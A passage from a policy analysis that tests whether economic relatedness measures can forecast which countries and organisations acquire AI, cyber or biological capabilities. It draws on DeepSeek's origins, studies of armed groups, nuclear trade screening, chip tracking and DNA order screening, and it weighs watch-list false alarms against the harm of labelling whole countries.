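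They compared ways of predicting which countries would come to specialise in twelve electric-vehicle products between 2012 and 2023. One measure was a product's average proximity to the products a country already exported well, which counts only direct links. Another was closeness, which also counts indirect links, so a product can count as near if two strong links in a row connect it to something the country already exports well.

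Closeness predicted entry into electric-vehicle products, but the measures based on direct links did not. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness raised the odds of entry by 52%, which would turn a 10% chance into about 14%. When Ledebur and colleagues looked at all products, however, the measures based on direct links had the larger effects. The best measure therefore depended on the target, and an agency would have to choose one before knowing the result. The test also involved some hindsight, because the network was built from 2022 trade data, near the end of the period it was meant to explain.

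The researchers could not run the same test on companies because the supplier database has no dates, so they could only compare rankings. Germany had the most potential in the trade data, but Switzerland, South Korea, Canada, the Netherlands and China ranked higher in the company data. Poland, Vietnam and Portugal ranked lower in the company data than in the trade data.

The two rankings differ partly because the supplier database covers only the car industry, while trade data also include the machinery and electronics that a newcomer might build on. Ownership is a further complication, because it is unclear whether the output of Tesla's German factory should count as Germany's ability or an American company's.

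### From a hedge fund to a language-model laboratory

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015. The fund trades using mathematical models instead of human judgement. In 2021, an agency that sorted organisations by industry would have put High-Flyer with other investment funds, far from any software company. In 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would set up a research group, which became DeepSeek, to pursue artificial general intelligence, or AI that surpasses people at most valuable work.

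Other records would have put the fund much closer to AI. Baptista, who reviewed High-Flyer's websites and social media posts for Reuters, reports that the fund used AI models to choose investments. It opened a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips in 2020 for 200 million yuan, and completed another of about 10,000 a year later for 1 billion yuan. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) also dates Liang's purchases of thousands of chips to 2021.

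In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a technical paper co-written by Liang, the engineers who ran the larger cluster confirm that it had 10,000 A100 chips and dated from 2021 (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). They built it to train deep-learning models and wrote their own software to move data between chips, schedule jobs and recover from hardware failures. A language-model laboratory needs all of these skills.

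The match was imperfect. The engineers had chosen a cheaper version of the chip because most models in 2021 needed little memory, and they had to add faster connections when language models arrived.

暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023) cited an estimate that at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 graphics chips. High-Flyer was one of them, alongside big technology companies. An agency tracking chips would have had High-Flyer on a very short list.

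The evidence on staff is weaker. Some people and methods presumably came from the fund, since DeepSeek began as its deep-learning research branch, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. But Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025) describes DeepSeek's employees as mainly graduates and doctoral students. A fund and a laboratory may both hire mathematically trained programmers without staff moving from one to the other. However, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team amid agentic AI* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek hired an engineer directly from the trading firm Jane Street to help turn its models into agents.

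Invented figures show how much the measure depends on the agency's categories. If the agency sorts organisations by industry, language-model laboratories might have a proximity of 0.5 to software publishing, 0.4 to university research and 0.1 to investment funds. If it sorts them by what they have, the proximities might be 0.4 to large chip clusters, 0.4 to machine-learning staff and 0.2 to large collections of text.

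| Organisation | Density by industry | Density by what it has |
|---|---|---|
| Fund with chips and machine-learning staff | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Software publisher with machine-learning staff only | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The formula is the same in both columns, but the order of the publisher and the fund is reversed, so the agency would watch the publisher in one case and the fund in the other.

Knowing that DeepSeek succeeded makes the last column easy to prefer. In 2021, a forecaster might reasonably have given more weight to text and experience with search engines, which would have favoured a company such as Baidu. A single success also cannot show how many false alarms the measure would have produced. A fair back-test would list every organisation that had similar chips and staff in 2021 and count how many went on to build a competitive language model.

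Neither set of categories accounts for motive. Baptista reports that Liang held 99% of High-Flyer's voting rights, so his interest in AI could redirect the whole fund. A fund with the same chips but a different owner might have kept trading.

### People and model outputs

An organisation can gain know-how quickly by hiring people who already have it. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left the main AI model team at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, within a year, and that about 30 of them went to its rival Tencent. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) reports that the phone maker Xiaomi hired DeepSeek's Luo Fuli in November 2025 to lead its AI laboratory. Other DeepSeek researchers left for Tencent, ByteDance and a self-driving company.

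These moves fit the idea behind skill relatedness, but national job statistics would barely register them. A few senior people may change what a laboratory can do, but a labour-flow network needs many moves to give reliable links. Most of the new employers also already worked on AI, so the moves are better evidence of who is getting stronger than of who will enter the field next. Flows can also stop quickly. 冯 says that few departures from DeepSeek have become public since it raised outside money and gave important staff share options.

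Laboratories can also learn from each other's models through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or about 1% of the total. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

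Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China, so it has an interest in how people read these figures. If the figures are right, they partly support the view that ability spreads by copying, because distillation let the laboratories acquire skills that no record of their staff or products would have shown. But all three laboratories could already train large models, and Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. An organisation without chips or engineers could collect the same answers but would have little use for them.

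### Groups that publish no portfolio

Armed groups do not publish accounts or patents, so researchers have looked for other traits that predict which of them adopt new methods. Much of this work concerns suicide bombing. Michael Horowitz used it as a case to argue that established groups struggle to change. According to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted suicide bombing. Fatah, part of the Palestine Liberation Organization, adopted it almost two decades after it appeared. All three groups were experienced with violence, so a density score based on their existing methods would probably have ranked them as likely adopters.

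In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz also found that links between groups affect who adopts the method. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it reportedly still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before its 1998 embassy bombings. This looks like tacit knowledge passing from one organisation to another.

Other researchers dispute the theory's claims about organisational change. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli found that the case of suicide bombing no longer supports these claims once they correct problems in the research design. They think groups adopt suicide bombing because it helps them against enemies with better technology. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they add that a group's size is a better guide to its flexibility than its age, the measure Horowitz used. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide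 Bombings* proposes another factor, whether the surrounding culture is collectivist.

Research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is closer to the agency's concern. *Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) found that groups were more likely to seek these weapons if they had alliances with other groups and were based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong international connections. Religious ideology made no significant difference. *Breaking taboos*, a study of 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012, found that few sought such weapons, and that groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely to seek them.

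Little of this is relatedness in the product-space sense. An alliance can give a group access to a partner's skills, but density counts only the group's own. Size and age are meant to show how easily a group can change, regardless of what it already does.

The result on cultural sites looks the most similar, because it links two activities that the same groups tend to take up. The link more likely reflects a willingness to break taboos than shared skills, since attacking a monument doesn't teach a group to handle a pathogen. A network built from such data would therefore partly measure motive. It might predict better than a network based on skills, though not for the reason the theory gives. Predictions based only on skills and equipment can be wrong, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons showed.

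The small number of cases limits any such network. Suppose that 5 of 140 groups seek these weapons, 20 attack cultural sites and 3 do both. A group that attacks cultural sites is about four times as likely as the average group to seek the weapons, but 17 of the 20 do not. If historians reclassified one of the 3 as not seeking the weapons, the proximity between the two activities would fall by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10.

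Criminal groups leave more evidence, because many advertise their services online. An agency could treat each seller's past listings as a portfolio and see which services sellers tend to offer together. However, sellers can change names, which would split one portfolio into several, and past listings would not show any skill a group had just hired or rented.

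## Using relatedness to guide monitoring

An agency with a limited budget has three options. It can use relatedness to rank countries and organisations, then watch those near the top. It can instead monitor inputs and events, such as large purchases of AI chips, new model releases, misuse of AI accounts and suspicious orders for DNA. Or it can assume that dangerous capabilities will spread no matter whom it watches, and spend the money on defence.

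Economists already recommend relatedness rankings to governments planning development. Juhász and colleagues suggest that governments recruit experts in complex software technologies close to their country's existing strengths, and recommend GitHub data as a cheap, reproducible guide. Moon and colleagues publish their scores for AI-enabling goods on a public dashboard, which they call a preliminary complement to publication and patent counts.

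A ranking is attractive for monitoring because it covers actors who have not yet done anything. A country appears in it before buying any chips or ordering any DNA, so a ranking could in principle give years of notice, but it also produces many false alarms.

### The arithmetic of a watch list

Suppose that a dangerous capability has a base rate of 0.5%, meaning that about one of 190 countries will gain it in the next few years. In the GitHub study, one standard deviation of density added 2.6 points to a 5.5% chance of entry in the plain model, and 7.2 points in the model with country and bundle effects. The chance of entry therefore rose by a factor of

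$$\frac{5.5 + 2.6}{5.5} \approx 1.5 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{5.5 + 7.2}{5.5} \approx 2.3$$

With a base rate of 0.5%, about 1 in 136 to 1 in 87 flagged countries would be actual entrants, compared with 1 in 200 countries picked at random. If the agency watched 30 countries with this density, its list would include only 23% to 36% of the expected entrants.

The biggest assumption is that relatedness predicts dangerous capabilities as well as it predicts public code, which nobody has tested. The calculation also carries over the ratio from public code rather than the increase of 2.6 percentage points. If we added 2.6 points to 0.5% instead, one flag in 32 would be real, but the same rule would give a country one standard deviation below average a −2.1% chance, which is impossible.

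The upper figure is probably too optimistic, because nobody could have known the country effects in advance. The model with bundle effects alone gives about once in 107. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between roughly once in 190 and once in 60.

A shorter list should have a higher share of correct flags. If densities follow a bell curve, the top 10 of 190 countries average about two standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 103 to 1 in 55 of their flags would be correct. The base rate matters even more. For a capability that 5% of countries will gain, about 1 in 14 to 1 in 9 flags at one standard deviation above the mean would be correct.

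### When a second check makes the list worthwhile

A list with so many errors can still be useful if the agency can dismiss most of them cheaply. Suppose that a full investigation takes 100 hours, but an analyst can first spend one hour looking for job adverts or purchases that fit the capability. This quick check passes 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones. If $p$ is the share of flags that are real, the number of hours needed to find each real case is

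$$\frac{1 + 100\,[0.8p + 0.05(1-p)]}{0.8p}$$

| | No ranking | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases among those flagged | 1 in 200 | 1 in 136 | 1 in 87 |
| Real cases among those that pass the check | 1 in 13 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 6 |
| Hours per real case, investigating every flag | 20,000 | 13,600 | 8,700 |
| Hours per real case, with the quick check first | 1,600 | 1,100 | 750 |

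The quick check cuts the work to about a twelfth, while the ranking alone cuts it to between just under half and two-thirds. The list is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a real case early outweighs 750 to 1,100 hours of work plus any harm from false suspicion.

The check has to be quick and good at telling real cases from false ones. If it took 50 hours and passed half of the false cases, finding each real case would take about 17,000 hours at the lower estimate, more than if the agency investigated every flag. The check should also use different evidence from the ranking. Counting a country's programmers, for example, would add little because the density score already reflects what they do.

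Because this check is so quick, the agency might not need to rank countries. In about 1,200 hours, it could check all 190 and fully investigate the ten or so that passed, without missing entrants whose density is low. A ranking is more useful when there are too many candidates for even a quick check, as with tens of thousands of companies, or when each check requires help from another government.

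### A precedent from nuclear trade

In the closest precedent, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats, spent two years looking for companies buying equipment for nuclear weapons programmes (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, *Signals in the Noise*, 2021). Their data came from bills of lading, the shipping documents that name the sender and receiver of a consignment.

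C4ADS started with 55 organisations that the American or Japanese government had identified as buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme. It found the foreign companies that sold to them, then looked for other Pakistani companies that bought from the same sellers. From about 36,000 shipments, it identified 3,080 new names of possible concern, which it ranked by risk and investigated. The US Commerce Department later added at least six of the companies that C4ADS considered especially risky to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it.

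The project also tested an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct records. The engineers trained it on shipments by companies with no reported link to a weapons programme. It learned to reconstruct ordinary shipments accurately, so a large error suggested a shipment was unusual. The model screened 4.3 million rows of trade data and gave analysts 50 new leads. The Commerce Department later listed at least four of the companies in those leads.

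One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a research laboratory and enrichment plant. Analysts found no trace of its business online or in company registers, but it had received lathes, heat exchangers and measuring instruments. It had no recorded trade with companies already linked to weapons programmes, so a manual search had missed it. The United States later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

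The online summary of NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports a combined total of at least ten listed entities, but only four came from the screening of over four million records. Four out of 50 is 8%, much better than one in 87. This is only a rough measure of precision, because some of the other 46 may be weapons buyers that the government has not listed, and a listing does not prove that a company was guilty.

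A simpler model in the same project was far more accurate at a different task, recognising known companies whose names appeared in different forms. It flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments, and analysts found only two false positives after an hour's review. However, it was poor at finding new companies.

### Why transactions worked better than national profiles

These companies would not have stood out in national statistics. If 50 of Pakistan's 36,000 recorded shipments had gone to secret weapons buyers, they would have made up 0.14% of the total, too little to notice among ordinary changes in trade. Even screening individual shipments by product code was little help in finding new companies, because the codes are too broad to separate nuclear equipment from ordinary machinery.

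Transactions also gave the model enough examples to learn what normal trade looks like, because there are millions of shipments but fewer than 200 countries. Each lead also identified a company whose address, owners and suppliers an analyst could check. If the check confirmed the suspicion, the government could restrict that company without restricting the rest of the country.

The Pakistani exercise did use a form of relatedness, since it treated companies as close if they shared suppliers. Sharing a supplier of specialised equipment is much more specific evidence than the fact that two industries often occur in the same country.

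In Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that buyers who know about the method could change their behaviour to hide the signals. He also doubts that the study shows the benefits outweigh the costs. Ernest Moniz, co-chair of NTI, argues that the method has "enormous deterrent value". Both could be right, because a buyer who has to find new suppliers and invent a plausible business loses time and money even if nobody catches them.

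### Watching chips, releases, accounts and DNA orders

Advocates of input monitoring want comparable records for AI and have made the most progress with chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because some schemes may go undetected. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and they can be diverted at any of these sales.

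Jacob Feldgoise and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, compared ways of checking where a chip is. Their preferred method, described in Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise, times signals between the chip and trusted servers. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method. The researchers recommend using inspections to follow up the leads it produces, the same two-step design as a watch list with a second check.

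Congress has considered both technical checks and informants. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said the Senate's defence bill was likely to include the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, announced that the Senate had passed a bill to reward people who report illegal exports. An informant may know what a buyer intends, which neither a chip's location nor a density score can show.

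Chip tracking is best for finding projects that need thousands of chips, such as training a leading model. It would miss someone misusing a small model on a few graphics cards. For that kind of misuse, the model's release is the more important event. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models directly affect risk. From the release date, the agency knows when many more people could start misusing the model, though not who will.

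For hosted models, the provider's logs show what an account holder asks for, which is much more direct evidence of intent than a country's skills. The provider has no such logs when someone downloads a model and runs it privately.

DNA orders are the nearest biological equivalent of a bill of lading. A supplier that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Such screening also produces many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a million orders are malicious, and that the software flags 9 of them along with 0.5% of the honest orders. Only about one flagged order in 560 would be malicious. Suppliers can tolerate this because flagged orders are easy to check. The supplier knows who placed the order, can ask what it is for, and can hold the DNA until it gets a good answer.

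Screening can detect only orders placed with suppliers that screen, and it can't detect a trained insider who already has the material. The agency would learn more if suppliers shared reports of refused orders, since a customer turned away by one supplier could otherwise try another.

### Finding the missing piece

The agency can't watch every input, so it needs to know which one a particular actor still lacks. A newer version of the product space might reveal this, which a density score doesn't. *From Products to Capabilities* (Schetter, Diodato and colleagues, 2024) calls its version "genotypic" because it describes a product's ingredients, much as genes describe an organism. The ordinary product space is "phenotypic" because it uses only the visible results.

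They measured ingredients by occupation. American employment data showed which of 444 occupations each of 88 industries uses, and the researchers assumed that the same industry needs the same occupations everywhere. If a country exports an industry's goods, they credit it with all the occupations that industry requires. Let $P_{pa}$ be 1 if product $p$ needs occupation $a$, and $C_{ca}$ be 1 if country $c$ has it. The country's genotypic density for the product is the share of the required occupations it already has:

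$$\mu_{cp} = \frac{\sum_a C_{ca} P_{pa}}{\sum_a P_{pa}}$$

Between 1992 and 2016, for example, Vietnam moved from industries such as footwear and furniture into computers, semiconductors and other electronics. The researchers estimate that this required about 40 new capabilities, including those of materials scientists and computer hardware engineers.

Suppose advanced attack software needs systems programmers, network engineers, testers, people who find software flaws and people who run operations. A country that has all of these except people who find flaws scores 4/5, or 0.8. The agency could watch for signs that the country is acquiring this skill, such as new training courses, recruitment abroad or purchases of undisclosed flaws. A country that lacked only network engineers would also score 0.8, but it would need watching more urgently because it could hire them easily. The list of missing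 skills is therefore more useful than the score.

The genotypic version does not predict much better than ordinary density. With both, the chance of entering a product within five years rose from about 1–2% at low density to 5–7% at high density. The genotypic score ranked cases more consistently, since the chance of entry rose across its whole range but levelled off about halfway up the range of ordinary density. Predictions improved when Schetter and colleagues added the education that the missing occupations require and the education a country's people have.

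The method overstates some countries' skills. The researchers credit Angola with 138 of the 444 occupations because of its only speciality in their data, oil and gas extraction. They also assume that a country can't import skills, which is wrong if it can hire foreign hackers or use an AI model instead. And no employment survey lists the staff of a secret weapons programme, so experts would have to list the required skills themselves.

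*Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) proposes going further by mapping how closely capabilities are related. The agency could use this map to estimate which missing skill a country would find easiest to develop.

### Should governments slow the spread or prepare for it?

Supporters of non-proliferation want to keep the most dangerous models out of reach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that terrorists and rogue states could use widely available models to cause catastrophic harm, and that governments will find it harder to agree on a pause if more actors can do frontier AI research. On this view, chip controls and secure model weights are worthwhile even if they only slow proliferation.

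In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that such attacks are a serious danger but doubts that governments can restrict a fixed level of ability for long, because the cost of reaching it falls so quickly. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, and controls become more intrusive while working less well.

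The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear non-proliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce it only because weapons need enriched uranium, which has no equivalent in software.

Toner proposes preparing during the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Operators of critical infrastructure could fix their systems, and health authorities could improve disease detection, stockpile protective equipment and screen DNA orders. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it spreads, as well as trying to limit the spread.

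Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace their insecure systems, and free models catch up with closed ones after 7 months. If the work starts when the closed model appears, hospitals are exposed for 17 months. Delaying the free model by 6 months would cut this to 11 months, and so would a forecast of the capability that led hospitals to start work 6 months earlier. Toner supports both limited delays and better forecasts, so she disagrees with many supporters of non-proliferation mainly about how long controls can last and what they are for. She also thinks chip controls could still limit how many actors can train frontier models.

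Other papers stress how short the buffer could be. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that defences depend on the time between a laboratory telling governments about a capability and malicious actors gaining it. That time could shrink if AI speeds up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so preparing after the capability arrives would be too late. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends preparing now for misuse of open-weight models, to supplement efforts to govern them.

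For monitoring, it matters most to forecast what will become possible and when. Relatedness predicts who might acquire a capability, which matters mainly if the capability spreads slowly, as some laboratory skills may. In that case, knowing who is closest to acquiring it could help governments decide where to act first.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that policymakers should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared is much worse than building ways to test models before they are needed. This is a good reason to accept false alarms about a capability, but a weaker reason to accept them about a country. A hospital that improves its security benefits even if no attack comes, whereas false suspicion harms a country.

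### Old data, private code and evasion

Relatedness data arrive too late for most warnings. Moon and colleagues published their scores in September 2026 using trade data that end in 2023, and the GitHub study's data also end in 2023. Several generations of AI models have appeared since then. The NTI project, by contrast, received new trade records every week. It once investigated a suspicious shipment and circulated its findings within two days of the ship's arrival.

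Faster updates would not reveal closed-source software or other hidden work. The agency could add job adverts and research papers, but a government that wanted to hide a team could keep it out of those as well. The agency should therefore never clear a country of suspicion just because its score is low.

A country that knew about the ranking could also easily change its score by telling its programmers to keep their code private or publish in unrelated languages. A chip cluster is harder to hide because it needs hardware and electricity, although its owner can disguise who uses it. The agency should give most weight to signals that are hard to fake, and keep some random checks so that evaders can't be sure of escaping notice.

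Publishing the ranking would help outsiders find its mistakes, but it would also help people trying to evade monitoring. One compromise is to publish the method and its past accuracy while keeping current scores private.

### The harm of labelling a whole country

A recent American rule shows how suspicion of a country can affect everyone in it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported in November that the United States would require licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary had decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips going elsewhere. The rule concerns smuggling, but a public watch list based on relatedness could lead to similar treatment.

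*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore responded by saying it did not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry.

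According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts qualifying users with American headquarters. An honest Malaysian company would still need a licence that a qualifying American competitor in the same country would not. The Center for AI Safety, which supports location checks, argues that tracking individual chips would let the government avoid choosing between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling.

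A relatedness list would burden innocent countries even more. At the odds worked out above, there is a 70–80% chance that no country on a published list of 30 would go on to gain the capability. The listed countries might lose investment, and their scientists might lose visas or research partners. The agency should therefore use the score only to decide where to look, and require evidence about a particular organisation before anyone imposes a restriction.

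Monitors could also use relatedness to decide which countries to help. Countries with low density for defensive security probably have few people who can protect their hospitals and power grids, so they may need outside support before attack tools spread. Mistakenly helping a country that could have managed alone would do much less harm than a false accusation.

### The best early signal for each capability

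The most useful signal depends on whether an actor has to make a capability, obtain it or put it to use.

| Capability | Most useful early signal | What the signal could miss | Value of relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing advanced attack software | Recruitment and training of people who find software flaws | Secret government units | Moderate, for showing where recruits are |
| Attacking poorly defended systems | Release of an open-weight model with stronger hacking skills | Resold access to closed models | Very low |
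| Spying with purchased tools | Spyware vendors' sales and export licences | Sales through intermediaries | Very low for buyers, moderate for sellers |
| Misusing a hosted AI model | Suspicious account activity | Models running on private machines | Very low |
| Training a frontier AI model | Large chip purchases and checks on where chips are | Rented computing power | Moderate, if it counts chips and staff |
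| Making biological design tools | Research papers and a team's earlier tools | Private company work | Moderate, but untested |
| Obtaining biological design tools | Public release of code or weights | Private sharing | Very low |
| Producing a biological agent | Suspicious DNA orders, checked against laboratory purchases | Trained insiders and suppliers that do not screen | Low to moderate, if it measures laboratory skills |
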